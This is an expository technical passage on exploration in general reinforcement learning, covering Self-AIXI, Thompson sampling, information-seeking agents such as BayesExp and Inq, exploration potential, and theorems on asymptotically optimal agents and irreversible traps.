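*A Model-Free Universal AI* proves this with a game in episodes of $H$ steps that gives a reward only at the end. An episode in which every action is 1 earns a reward of 1. An episode that starts with action 1 but includes any other action earns nothing, and one that starts with any other action earns a small fixed reward, say 0.2. Suppose AIQI observes a player who completes the sequence in only 10% of the episodes that start with action 1. Starting with action 1 then yields 0.1 on average, compared with 0.2 for any other start. AIQI therefore estimates that action 1 is the worse start, although always playing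 1 would earn five times as much as the alternative.

An agent with an accurate model of the game would not make this mistake, because it could work out what would happen if it completed the sequence itself. This is a reason to prefer a model of the environment to a predictor of returns when an agent starts by learning from records of other agents' behaviour.

### An agent that predicts its own actions

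Self-AIXI keeps such a model and predicts its own behaviour separately. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, introduced it in 2023. The agent has AIXI's mixture $\xi$ over environments and a second mixture $\zeta$ over policies, which it updates on its own past actions. For each available action it computes

$$Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a),$$

the value of taking $a$ now and then behaving as $\zeta$ predicts, in the environment that $\xi$ predicts. It takes the action with the highest value. AIXI has to search through all its future choices, whereas Self-AIXI maximises only over the next one and lets its self-model supply the rest.

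Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's expected value in the mixture converges to AIXI's, which is the best achievable there. They assumed that the policy class contains Self-AIXI's own policy, which is again a grain-of-truth assumption. They also assumed a condition they call "sensible off-policy". It requires the expected shortfall from the optimal value after the worst next action to be less than $1/\gamma$ times the expected shortfall after the action the agent takes. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the shortfall after the worst action may be only about 1% larger. Catt and colleagues conjectured that the condition holds except in exotic classes.

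The hall shows how the agent can fail without it. Suppose that Self-AIXI knows both the hall and the room perfectly, including the reward in the box. Its self-model gives a probability of 96% to the policy "stay in the hall, and leave the room if ever in it" and 4% to "stay in the hall, but keep opening the box if ever in the room". Being in the room then has an estimated value of

$$0.96 \cdot 0.18 + 0.04 \cdot 1 \approx 0.213,$$

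so going there is worth $0.9 \cdot 0.213 \approx 0.19$, less than the 0.2 from staying. The agent stays. Both policies predicted that, so their probabilities never change.

If the agent ever found itself in the room, it would open the box, because it computes a higher value for that than for leaving. The second policy is therefore its actual policy, and the self-model contains the truth. The agent is right about its environment but wrong about what it would do in the room, and it never goes there to find out. (Measured by the behaviour the self-model predicts, the shortfall is 0.79 after going and 0.70 after staying. The ratio of 1.12 just exceeds the permitted $1/0.9 \approx 1.11$.)

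Following a criticism by Cole Wyeth, *A Model-Free Universal AI* removes the condition by adding random actions at a fixed rate. In the example, a random action soon takes the agent to the room, where it opens the box, and its self-model learns from that. The modified agent is asymptotically optimal to within a tolerance that depends on the exploration rate. The proof still requires the agent's classes to contain the true environment and the agent's own policy.

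Catt and colleagues also show that the original Self-AIXI is self-optimising under the further assumption that the self-model is already nearly as good, by the agent's own estimates, as the policies that do well. They had not found interesting classes in which this assumption holds.

### Drawing a model from the posterior

An agent that acts at random 10% of the time chooses those actions without using its evidence, so they are as likely to include a treatment that has failed a thousand times as one that has failed once. In 1933, William Thompson proposed a more selective rule, in which the agent draws one hypothesis from its posterior, acts as though that hypothesis were true, updates its beliefs on the result and draws again.

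Suppose that treatment A has cured 5 of 10 patients and treatment B has failed with its only patient, and that the doctor began with a uniform prior on each cure rate. She draws a cure rate for each treatment from the posterior and gives the one with the higher draw. The probability that a cure rate drawn for B exceeds a given number $a$ is $(1-a)^2$. Averaging this over the posterior for A gives

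$$\Pr(\text{B}) = \frac{6 \cdot 7}{12 \cdot 13} \approx 0.27.$$

She therefore gives B to the next patient with a probability of about 27%. If B had failed five times, the probability would be about 4%. The 27% probability stays above zero however many more patients she treats with A. If A's average stays at 0.5, it moves towards 25% for as long as she doesn't try B again.

Thompson sampling also helps the doctor who considers only two cure rates for B, 90% and 10%, and whose Bayes-optimal plan was to abandon B after one failure. After that failure, she still gives the higher rate a probability of 6.9%, so she gives B to each further patient with that probability until new evidence changes her belief.

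In a finite MDP, where the method is usually called posterior sampling, the agent draws complete tables of rewards and transition probabilities. It solves the Bellman equation for these tables, follows the resulting policy for an episode and updates the posterior. Suppose the agent in the hall knows where every action leads but has a uniform prior over the reward in the box. If it draws a reward $r$, going to the room and repeatedly opening the box is worth $0.9\,r$, which exceeds 0.2 when $r$ is above 0.22. The agent therefore has about a 78% chance of going to open the box after its first draw.

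Malcolm Strens proposed this method for MDPs in 2000 without a theoretical analysis, and later researchers proved regret bounds for it. It draws an MDP and runs an ordinary planning computation on it, whereas UCRL2 has to search for the best MDP within a set of confidence intervals.

### How long to follow a sampled model

Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, extended the method to any countable class of environments. Their agent repeats two steps:

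1. Draw an environment $\rho$ from the posterior $w(\cdot \mid h_{<t})$.
2. Follow the optimal policy for $\rho$ for $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ steps, where $\varepsilon_t$ falls towards zero as the agent ages.

The second step lasts for an effective horizon because a good plan may need that long to produce a reward. Suppose a reward lies at the end of a path of 20 unrewarded steps. The agent assigns this environment a probability of 0.1, and in every other environment it considers, the best policy is to turn back at once. An agent that draws a new environment at every step reaches the end with probability $0.1^{20}$, since it has to draw the right one 20 times in a row, while an agent that keeps its sample for all 20 steps gets there with a probability of 0.1 per draw.

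Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun suggested Thompson sampling for general environments in 2010, sampling a new model at every step. Leike and colleagues note that the earlier convergence proof required a finite class of environments and two strong assumptions, one about how the posterior behaves and one about how similar the environments are. Following each sampled model for a horizon removes the need for these assumptions.

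### What Thompson sampling guarantees

Leike and colleagues' proof that the agent is asymptotically optimal in mean, whatever the true environment $\mu$ in the class, runs as follows:

1. The posterior weights converge, and the weight of $\mu$ stays above zero. The environments whose weights vanish no longer matter.
2. By on-policy convergence, the remaining environments come to agree about the histories that the agent's own policy produces.
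3. With positive probability, the agent draws any one of these environments and follows its optimal policy. So the environments must also come to agree about what each of these optimal policies would lead to.
4. Let $\rho$ be the environment that the agent has drawn. Since $\rho$ and $\mu$ agree about both optimal policies,

$$V^*_\mu = V^{\pi^*_\mu}_\mu \approx V^{\pi^*_\mu}_\rho \le V^{\pi^*_\rho}_\rho \approx V^{\pi^*_\rho}_\mu,$$

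and the policy that the agent is following is almost optimal in $\mu$.

AIXI's behaviour doesn't satisfy step 3, because AIXI may never follow the policy that is optimal in the true environment. AIQI follows it by chance, but the probability shrinks exponentially with the length of the plan. In the proof for Thompson sampling, the corresponding probability is about $w^2$, where $w$ is the posterior weight of the environment in question. The weight is squared to allow for a plan that continues past the next draw. If $w = 1/100$, the probability is one in 10,000 for a plan of any length, whereas the probability of taking 20 unlikely actions at an exploration rate of 10% is one in $10^{26}$.

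This advantage depends on the prior. Every code has the same tiny weight on the combination lock that gives no hints, so the agent has to try the codes one by one, as any other agent would. A bad prior can also make the wait extremely long. Leike and colleagues point out that some environment classes contain the mixture $\xi$ itself. If $\xi$ has a prior weight of 0.999, its posterior weight stays at 0.999, and the agent acts like AIXI after about 999 of every 1,000 draws. The theorem still holds, but it gives no rate of convergence.

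Thompson sampling does not meet the strong standard. In the counterexample of Leike and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 1/2, and a sequence of two other actions might lead to a higher reward after some unknown time. The agent has to keep trying the sequence, because no failed attempt rules out a later time. After the first action in the sequence, turning back would be best in the true environment, but the agent is still following its plan for the sampled environment, so it takes the second action. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its value is then at least 0.045 below the optimum, and this happens infinitely often. Leike and colleagues left open whether Thompson sampling meets the weak standard.

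Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean, so it also has sublinear regret in recoverable environments, under mild conditions on the discount weights. Without recoverability, even an agent that knows the environment can have linear regret, because it maximises discounted reward. Suppose the agent must make a permanent choice between a reward of 0.6 on every step and a reward of 1 followed by 0.3 on every later step. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the second option has a normalised value of 0.65, so the agent takes it and then gets 0.3 less on every later step than the first option would have given.

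### Where sampling explores badly

Thompson sampling may explore when exploring isn't worthwhile. Leike and colleagues describe a machine with one lever that pays $1-\varepsilon$ and $n$ others, one of which pays 1 while the rest pay nothing. Every environment in the class has a lever better than the first, so a Thompson sampling agent never pulls the first lever. Even if it samples a new environment after every pull, it tries about $n/2$ of the other levers before it finds the best one.

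With $n = 1{,}000$, $\varepsilon = 0.005$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the Bayes-optimal agent always pulls the first lever and loses 5 units of reward in a thousand pulls. Thompson sampling loses about 500, and needs some 100,000 pulls before its better lever makes up for this loss. The optimistic doctor with a thousand untested treatments had the same problem.

Sampling can also miss an easy way to learn. Suppose a sign on the back of the machine names the best lever, and reading it takes one step and earns no reward. The Bayes-optimal agent reads the sign if the gain lasts long enough to make up for the lost step. Thompson sampling never reads it, because the optimal policy for any environment the agent might draw pulls that environment's best lever at once. An optimistic agent ignores the sign for the same reason, so an agent that should read it needs a rule that values information directly.

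## Exploring for information

If a machine has 1,000 levers and a sign on its back that names the best one, an agent that values learning in itself reads the sign at once, but a Thompson sampling agent or an optimistic agent never does. At the start, every lever is equally likely to be the best, so the agent has about 10 bits of uncertainty, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. Reading the sign removes all 10 bits, whereas pulling one lever removes about 0.011 bits on average.

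The usual measure of what an agent learns from new experience $h'$ after a history $h$ compares its posterior before and after:

$$\mathrm{IG}(h' \mid h) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid hh') \log \frac{w(\nu \mid hh')}{w(\nu \mid h)}.$$

The information gain is zero if the posterior does not change. Its expected total over the agent's life cannot exceed the entropy of the prior, $\sum_\nu w(\nu)\log(1/w(\nu))$, which measures the agent's initial uncertainty. The agent can therefore run out of information to gain, and the guarantees for the agents below depend on this.

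### Surprise and information

Orseau defined the first knowledge-seeking agent in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011). It plans in a mixture of environments, as AIXI does, but it has no external reward, and its only goal is to explore its world. In place of a reward it counts the surprise of each percept,

$$-\log_2 \xi(e \mid ha).$$

A percept with probability 1/2 under the mixture is worth one bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 is worth ten. If every environment in the class is deterministic, a percept can surprise the agent only because the agent does not know which environment it is in, so looking for surprises leads it to evidence about which one it is.

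An agent that maximises expected surprise may learn nothing in a noisy environment. Suppose it can flip one of two coins. It knows that coin A is fair. Coin B lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, and the agent gives the 90% case a probability of 0.4, so its overall probability of heads from B is 0.42. (These are the numbers from the example of the two treatments, with heads for a cure.) The expected surprise is 1 bit for A and 0.98 bits for B. No observation with two outcomes can be more surprising on average than a fair coin, so the agent flips A forever and learns nothing, because it already knows that A is fair.

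Expected surprise is the sum of two parts, the expected information gain and the noise that would remain if the agent knew its environment.

| Coin | Expected surprise (bits) | Expected information gain | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.47 |

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) replaced surprise with information gain. Its agent flips B until it is almost certain which kind of coin B is. It expects to gain at most 0.97 bits, the entropy of its prior, and never has a reason to flip A. As Leike notes, the two agents value the same things in deterministic environments, because there is no noise.

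Both agents are strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments, according to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015). This is consistent with the theorem that no deterministic agent can be strongly optimal in that class, because the theorem concerns external reward. An ordinary agent has to stop testing at some point because testing means giving up reward, whereas a knowledge-seeking agent gets its reward from testing. Orseau and colleagues also show that the information-seeking agent avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps, where it would have little left to learn.

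### BayesExp explores in blocks

A builder usually wants reward, so later designs use information gain only to decide when to explore. Tor Lattimore introduced BayesExp in his thesis, *Theory of general reinforcement learning*. The agent has a threshold $\varepsilon_t$ that falls slowly towards zero, and it repeats one rule:

1. Compute the largest information gain that any policy can be expected to yield within the effective horizon $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$.
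2. If this exceeds $\varepsilon_t$, follow the most informative policy for $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ steps.
3. Otherwise, take one Bayes-optimal action.

Suppose a doctor who discounts by 0.9 per patient uses this rule with a threshold of $1/\sqrt{t}$ bits. Treatment A cures 50% of patients, and B cures either 90% or 10%. B has failed with its first patient, which lowers the probability that it cures 90% from 0.4 to 0.069. A Bayes-optimal doctor would never try B again. This doctor's remaining uncertainty about B is 0.36 bits, and at the eighth patient the threshold falls below the information she expects from a block of tests. She then gives B to ten patients in a row. If B cures 90%, she almost certainly finds out. If B cures 10%, she cures four fewer of those patients on average than she would have with A, and after a typical result she does not test B again for hundreds of trillions of patients.

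The threshold works because information gain limits how wrong the agent can be about any policy. The expected information gain of a policy $\pi$ equals $\sum_\nu w(\nu \mid h)\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu^\pi \,\|\, \xi^\pi)$. Here KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the mixture's predictions are from those of $\nu$. The true environment $\mu$ is one term of this sum, so if no policy offers more than $\varepsilon$, then for every policy

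$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu^\pi \,\|\, \xi^\pi) \le \frac{\varepsilon}{w(\mu \mid h)}.$$

With natural logarithms, Pinsker's inequality turns this into a bound on the total variation distance, $D \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. If $\varepsilon = 0.002$ and the posterior weight on the truth is 0.1, $D$ is at most 0.1 for every policy, including those the agent has never followed. On-policy convergence bounds $D$ only for the agent's own policy. Because the bound here also covers the truly optimal policy, the agent can no longer seriously underestimate the best achievable value.

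The same threshold limits how much the agent explores, because each exploration block yields more than $\varepsilon_t$ of information in expectation and the total is finite. With an entropy of 10, a threshold of 0.01 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the expected number of blocks is at most 1,000. Each lasts 459 steps, so together they take up less than 5% of the agent's first ten million steps. The share of steps spent exploring vanishes over time if $H_t(\varepsilon_t)/\varepsilon_t$ grows more slowly than $t$. Geometric discounting allows this, as do weights under which the horizon grows like $\sqrt{t}$, but weights like $1/t^2$ do not.

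Under this condition, BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. It cannot be strongly asymptotically optimal because it is deterministic, and each block commits it to a whole horizon of possibly unrewarded steps. In *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration*, Lattimore and Hutter (2014) combined the Bayes-optimal policy with an exploring one and proved finite bounds on the number of serious errors. In the worst case, this number grows no faster than is unavoidable for any algorithm, and it is lower in easier environments.

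### Inq explores with a falling probability

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, removed the commitment. Their agent, Inq (for "inquisitive"), decides afresh at every step whether to explore. It considers what they call expeditions, plans of $m$ steps that maximise expected information gain, for every length $m$. An expedition may start now or may have started $k$ steps ago, with $k < m$. Inq takes the next action of each such expedition with probability

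$$\rho = \min\Big\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\; \eta\, V^{\mathrm{IG}}\Big\},$$

where $V^{\mathrm{IG}}$ is the information gain that the agent expected from the expedition when it began, and $\eta$ is a constant. With the remaining probability it takes the Bayes-optimal action. The first term keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1, since there are $m$ starting points for each length and the sum of $1/(m(m+1))$ over all $m$ is 1.

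The agent in the hall has $\gamma = 0.9$, gets a reward of 0.2 for staying, and has never opened the box in the next room. It assigns a probability of 5% to the box always giving a reward of 1 and 95% to the box being empty. The Bayes-optimal agent stays, because going to look is worth only about 0.18. For Inq with $\eta = 1$, the two-step expedition "go, then open" is informative enough to reach its maximum probability of 1/12, so Inq leaves the hall within about 12 steps on average. Once Inq is in the room, opening the box is also the Bayes-optimal action. After opening it, Inq has nothing left to learn and starts no new expeditions.

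The proof that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal has four steps:

1. Inq completes an $m$-step expedition with probability at least $\rho^m$, and a completed expedition yields an expected information gain of at least $\rho/\eta$. If $\rho$ did not go to zero, the agent would expect to gain an infinite amount of information. With a prior of finite entropy that is impossible.
2. The probabilities of all expeditions therefore go to zero, and so does their sum.
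3. If the most informative $m$-step plan reveals almost nothing, then so does every other. The mixture's predictions for the next $m$ steps are then nearly correct whatever the agent does.
4. With a bounded horizon, some fixed $m$ covers nearly all the discount weight. The Bayes-optimal policy is then nearly optimal in the true environment, and Inq almost always follows it.

The ordinary universal prior can have infinite entropy, so Cohen and colleagues use weights proportional to $2^{-(1+\varepsilon)K(\nu)}$, which favour simple environments slightly more.

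The first step gives an explicit but very loose bound. The expected sum of $\rho^{m+1}$ over all steps is at most $m\,\eta$ times the entropy, divided by $w(\mu)$. For expeditions of five steps, $\eta = 1$, an entropy of 10 and a prior weight of 1/100 on the truth, the bound allows $\rho$ to stay at its maximum of 1/150 for some $6 \times 10^{16}$ steps. Inq has to choose a long expedition again at every step to complete it. Cohen and colleagues accept this inefficiency because the value of an agent locked into long expeditions would drop repeatedly.

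They suspect that the theorem fails if the horizon grows without limit. The mixture learns to predict the next $k$ steps for every fixed $k$, but an agent with a growing horizon may always need to predict further ahead than it has learned to. They also suspect, more tentatively, that no agent with such a horizon can be strongly optimal in all computable environments. Inq is not computable over the class of all computable environments, but it is computable over a finite class, and any Bayesian agent with a countable class can use the same rule.

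### Counting only the uncertainty that affects reward

Information gain weights all uncertainty about the environment equally. *Exploration Potential* (Leike, 2016) illustrates the problem with three levers whose payoffs average 0.6, 0.5 and −1, with equal Gaussian noise. Each lever is equally informative, so an agent that maximises information gain keeps pulling the third as often as the others. In 900 pulls, it pulls the third lever about 300 times and receives on average 1.6 less each time than the first lever would give, or 480 less in total. Yet if the noise has a standard deviation of 1, ten pulls place the third lever's average about five standard errors below 0.6. Separating 0.6 from 0.5 by even two standard errors takes around 800 pulls of each lever.

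His alternative, exploration potential, measures how badly the agent may be misjudging the policies that could turn out to be optimal:

$$\mathrm{EP}(h) = \sum_\nu w(\nu \mid h)\,\Big|V^{\pi^*_\nu}_\nu(h) - \hat V^{\pi^*_\nu}(h)\Big|,$$

where $\hat V^\pi$ is the agent's estimate of the value of $\pi$, such as $V^\pi_\xi$. For each environment, the formula takes the policy that is best there and compares its value in that environment with the agent's estimate. On the machine where lever A pays 0.5 and lever B pays 1 with probability 0.05 and otherwise 0, the case where B pays 1 contributes $0.05 \cdot |1 - 0.05| = 0.0475$. The other case contributes nothing, because the best policy there is to pull A, and the agent knows what A pays. If the agent only pulls A, exploration potential stays at 0.0475 for ever. One pull of B reduces it to zero.

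Leike proves that a vanishing exploration potential is sufficient for good behaviour in the following sense. If the agent switches to the policy with the highest estimated value, its loss is at most its forecast error plus

$$\frac{\mathrm{EP}(h)}{w(\mu \mid h)}.$$

On-policy convergence makes the forecast error go to zero. An agent that drives exploration potential to zero and gradually stops exploring therefore becomes optimal. If B's true reward in the example is 1, the extra term is $0.0475/0.05 = 0.95$, well above the true loss of 0.5, so the bound holds but is loose.

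Conversely, if an agent is asymptotically optimal in mean in every environment of the class, and each environment has a strongly unique optimal policy, then its exploration potential goes to zero in probability. Strong uniqueness means that any policy whose value approaches the optimum must also come to agree with the optimal policy in estimated value. The result can fail when policies tie. Suppose that A always pays 0.5, and that B either always pays 0.5 or always pays 0, with equal probability. An agent that always pulls A is optimal in both cases. But if the formula takes "pull B" as the optimal policy for the tied case, exploration potential stays at $0.5 \cdot |0.5 - 0.25| = 0.125$.

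An agent can compute its exploration potential without knowing the true environment, although the result depends on its prior. Information gain about which policy is optimal, a measure from Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy, is also necessary and sufficient. But information gain is measured in bits, while exploration potential is on the scale of rewards, so it is easier to weigh against the reward an agent gives up to run a test.

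Leike also tested MinEP, a rule that always takes the action expected to reduce exploration potential most. On a bandit with winning probabilities of 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4, its average regret after 10,000 steps was lower than that of UCB1, a standard optimistic algorithm, but higher than that of Thompson sampling. He warns that MinEP is generally poor at earning reward in MDPs. It worked in the bandit because the promising actions there are also the ones that reduce exploration potential.

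### Can one agent's data replace another's?

A builder cannot tell directly from either measure whether another way of exploring would have produced better data. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) propose a test for this in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* An intrinsic reward is one that the agent computes for itself, such as surprise or information gain. The test is whether someone who has one policy's history, but doesn't know which environment it came from, could generate histories that look as though another policy had produced them.

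Let $E$ be the distribution of histories that one policy produces in each environment $\nu$, and $T$ the same for the policy to be imitated. A decoder $G$ is a rule, possibly randomised, that converts a history from $E$ into an imitation of one from $T$. The error of the best decoder in its worst environment is

$$\delta(E,T) = \inf_G\, \sup_\nu\, d\big(G E(\nu),\, T(\nu)\big),$$

where $d$ is the total variation distance. One policy explores at least as well as another if it can imitate every finite stretch of the other's experience as closely as desired, given enough time to collect data. If the reverse fails, it explores strictly better. On the two-lever machine, an agent that has pulled B can imitate an agent that pulls A, because everyone knows that A pays 0.5. An agent that has only pulled A has to guess what B pays, and even with the best guess its error is 1/2.

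The main test case is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay or never. At the start, the agent permanently chooses one of two modes. *Inspect* reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves a display switched off. *Play* reveals nothing about the alarm but keeps the display on, and the display responds to button presses with digits and random colours. The agent knows the display's rule in advance and can hear the alarm in both modes.

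Inspecting is strictly better exploration. An agent that has inspected can copy the alarm signal and generate the display's output with its own coin flips. An agent that has played cannot reproduce the answer from the inspection, because any finite silence is compatible with a later alarm. Yet several common intrinsic rewards favour playing:

| Intrinsic reward | Preferred choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
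| bonus for rarely seen observations, over 64 or more steps | play | the display keeps showing a variety of labels |
| surprise, with any discount factor | play | the colours are unpredictable |
| empowerment, the agent's influence on what it will observe | play | the buttons change the digit |
| information gain, with any discount factor | inspect | the answer settles a question about the world |

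The row for surprise repeats the fair coin example. With the prior that Viteri and colleagues use, both modes give two bits of surprise at the start. After that, the display gives one bit every other step if it is on and none if it is off.

Measuring changes in belief is not enough. In another example, sixteen equally likely worlds differ in four hidden bits. One policy reveals all four bits at once, while another reveals three one at a time and never reveals the fourth. The table gives the total undiscounted reward.

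| Reward for a change of belief from $q$ to $p$ | Four bits at once | Three bits in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| information gain | 4 | 3 |
| Brier, $\sum (p-q)^2$ | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger, $\sum (\sqrt p - \sqrt q)^2$ | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| absolute change, $\sum \lvert p-q\rvert$ | 1.88 | 3 |

The last two rewards are higher for the policy that learns less. Several small changes in belief add up to a larger total reward than a single large change, so the agent gains by learning in stages. Expected information gain and expected Brier reward avoid this because their totals depend only on the agent's initial and final beliefs.

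Viteri and colleagues prove a theorem to this effect. It assumes a finite set of worlds, each with positive prior probability, and a continuous, strictly convex score $\Psi$ of the posterior, such as negative entropy (which corresponds to information gain) or the sum of squared probabilities (which corresponds to the Brier reward). If one policy explores strictly better than another, its expected total increase in $\Psi$, without discounting, is higher. If some policy can imitate all others, the policies with the highest total are exactly those that can. The proof needs a smallest prior probability $a$ so that a decoder with an average error of $\varepsilon$ has an error of at most $\varepsilon/a$ in every world. With sixteen equally likely worlds, an average error of 0.001 means an error of at most 0.016 in each.

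The alarm has infinitely many possible delays, so no such $a$ exists. Without discounting, every policy in this example gains the same two bits of information, because an agent that waits long enough becomes almost certain whether the alarm will ring. With discounting, inspecting is better because the agent gets part of that information earlier.

For an arbitrary set of worlds, Viteri and colleagues construct a score from the imitation errors themselves, but no algorithm can evaluate it in general. They also ran a small planning study on 22 sets of four or eight worlds. For each set, they computed three-step policies under several objectives, then measured how well the data from each policy could be used to imitate the hardest of 32,768 four-step policies. Minimising the average imitation error gave a lower worst-case error than maximising the Brier reward in 18 sets, the same error in two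 and a higher error in two.

This is weak evidence for using the new objective. The planner used each possible world's known responses, so no agent learned from samples, and the researchers chose the comparisons after looking at these cases. An earlier benchmark with a criterion fixed in advance produced no wins over the Brier reward. The criterion also ignores external reward, so an agent in the three-lever problem counts as exploring better when it keeps studying the lever that gives a reward of −1, provided the data could not otherwise be imitated.

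### The objection that pure exploration is irrational

Sunehag and Hutter object to any agent that has phases of only trying to reduce uncertainty, and they call the exploration rule of BayesExp irrational. In their example, also used in the section on optimism, an agent tests an option worth between 0 and 0.3 instead of one worth between 0.7 and 0.8, because the first range is wider. If all values in each range are equally likely, each test yields 0.6 less on average than choosing the other option.

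BayesExp and Inq explore less over time because there is less information left to gain. BayesExp spends a vanishing share of its steps on exploration, and Inq's probability of exploring goes to zero. Their exploration gives them guarantees in all computable environments, which neither AIXI nor its optimistic version has.

The example also assumes that testing an option reveals only what that option is worth. Reading the sign on the machine is known to earn exactly nothing, but it identifies the best of 1,000 levers. An agent that discards every option whose maximum value is low would never read the sign. Sunehag and Hutter could answer that a far-sighted Bayes-optimal planner would also read it.

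When the two options are unrelated, the objection applies to information gain but not to exploration potential. The second option is the best in every environment the agent considers possible, so uncertainty about the first adds nothing to exploration potential. Uncertainty about the second adds 0.025, which falls towards zero as the agent uses that option. Inq and BayesExp do not exclude irrelevant uncertainty in this way. They rank a test that gives up 0.6 equally with one that gives up 0.01 if both are expected to yield the same number of bits.

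## Guarding against irreversible mistakes

An agent can lose all its future reward by testing a single action. In the heaven-and-hell example from Hutter's 2000 paper, an agent must choose between two actions at its first step. One leads to the maximum reward for ever and the other to no reward for ever, and the agent cannot tell beforehand which is which.

Leike's pair of environments with swapped actions has the same structure. No agent can keep its regret low in both, because however it chooses, it can expect at most half of the achievable reward in at least one of them. More computing power or a better exploration rule doesn't help, because the agent can only find out which environment it is in by making the irreversible choice.

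Hutter considered counting the wrong choice as one error instead of a loss at every later step, and thought this was fairer in a sense. The asymptotic standards similarly do not penalise an agent for past ruin.

We can add a third action, *wait*, which gives a reward of 0.5 and leaves the choice open. An agent that always waits is safe, but its value stays 0.5 below the best achievable value forever, so it is not asymptotically optimal. An asymptotically optimal agent must eventually choose, and in one of the two versions it then has at least an even chance of going to hell.

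### Why asymptotic optimality leads to ruin

Cohen and colleagues proved that something similar holds far beyond this example. Their theorem concerns any event that could happen in the agent's lifetime, such as its destruction. They call an event accessible infinitely often if the following exist:

- a kind of situation that a program can recognise and that keeps recurring,
- a computable policy, a number of steps $k$ and a probability $\varepsilon > 0$, such that following the policy for $k$ steps from any such situation causes the event with a probability above $\varepsilon$.

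Otherwise the event becomes inaccessible. The theorem also assumes "No Heaven", meaning that the value in the true environment never approaches the maximum of 1. Rewards of 1 may still occur infinitely often, as long as they don't fill almost the whole effective horizon.

Under this assumption, if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, then with probability one every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. The proof has three steps:

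1. Suppose that the agent carries out some plan from a recurring situation only finitely often. Take a second environment that copies the true one until the agent carries out the plan once more, and then gives a reward of 1 for ever.
2. The agent never triggers the change, so it behaves the same in both environments, and its value stays clear of 1. But whenever it is one action away from completing the plan, that action would give it a value of 1. A strongly optimal agent cannot pass this up infinitely often. An induction on the length of the plan shows that it would have to. The agent therefore carries out every computable plan infinitely often.
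3. One of these plans causes the event with a probability above $\varepsilon$. The probability of escaping $n$ separate attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which goes to zero. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, it is about 0.005% after 10,000 attempts.

So the agent either destroys itself or permanently loses every recognisable opportunity to do so. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent with ordinary powers in the real world can normally destroy itself. They prove the same result for weakly optimal agents, about opportunities that arise in a lasting share of the agent's steps.

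The theorem does not specify when the ruin occurs. It also doesn't cover optimality in mean, or agents that are optimal only in a smaller class of environments that excludes the artificial heavens in step 1. Cohen and colleagues say that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all try everything, even without the No Heaven assumption, but they count Thompson sampling as weakly optimal, and the original convergence paper had left open whether it is.

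The theorem also doesn't show that other agents are safe. A greedy agent that overrates a deadly action will take it, and then can't correct its estimate. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) point out in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* that whether AIXI avoids traps depends on its prior. The proof of ruin doesn't apply to an agent that gives up asymptotic optimality, but the agent still needs some way to decide which risks to take.

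### How the discount factor affects risk-taking

Suppose a known action gives a reward of 0.5 per step. An untried action has a 10% chance of giving 1 on every use, an 89% chance of giving nothing, and a 1% chance of ending all reward for ever. One try shows which case is real. Trying it once, and going back to the known action if it gives nothing and isn't fatal, is worth

$$0.10 \cdot 1 + 0.89 \cdot \gamma \cdot 0.5 + 0.01 \cdot 0 = 0.1 + 0.445\,\gamma.$$

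This exceeds 0.5 if $\gamma$ is above 0.899, so a more patient agent is more willing to take the risk. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the step of reward lost in a failed test stops mattering, while the permanent gain and loss keep their full weight. With a known reward of 0.5, halfway between ruin and the maximum, a very patient agent runs the test whenever the permanent gain is more likely than ruin.

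Patience has the opposite effect if the danger recurs. Suppose the agent knows that each use of the second action gives a reward of 1 but has a 1% chance of ending all later reward. Using it for as long as possible is worth $(1-\gamma)/(1-0.99\gamma)$.

| Discount factor | Known action | One test with a 1% risk | Repeated use with a 1% risk each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.456 | 0.962 |
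| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.501 | 0.917 |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.541 | 0.503 |
| 0.999 | 0.5 | 0.545 | 0.091 |

At $\gamma = 0.99$ the agent just prefers the repeated risk, although it expects to last only about 100 steps.

The probabilities in the single test come from the prior, since the agent has never tried the action. If the agent instead gives ruin 10% and the large reward 1%, it never makes the test at any discount factor. (The dogmatic prior, an unfounded fear of ruin, is an extreme case.)

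### Excluding traps or dangerous actions

Most theory avoids the problem by assuming that there are no traps, because the environment is ergodic or has a finite diameter, or because somebody resets the agent after each episode. Safety as well as low regret then depends on the agent being able to recover from its mistakes. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, warns that algorithms built for sufficiently general classes of trap-free environments eventually enter every trap they encounter if the assumption is false. She considers this unacceptable for a spacecraft or in surgery, unless a simulation captures everything that matters.

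Cohen and colleagues point out that falsely assuming ergodicity can be catastrophic, whereas assuming the wrong kind of noise often makes an algorithm only slightly worse. They note that parents try to keep a child's surroundings nearly ergodic for years, so that the child may break an arm but not her neck. A builder can do the same for an agent in a laboratory, but has to expect the agent to meet new situations after it leaves.

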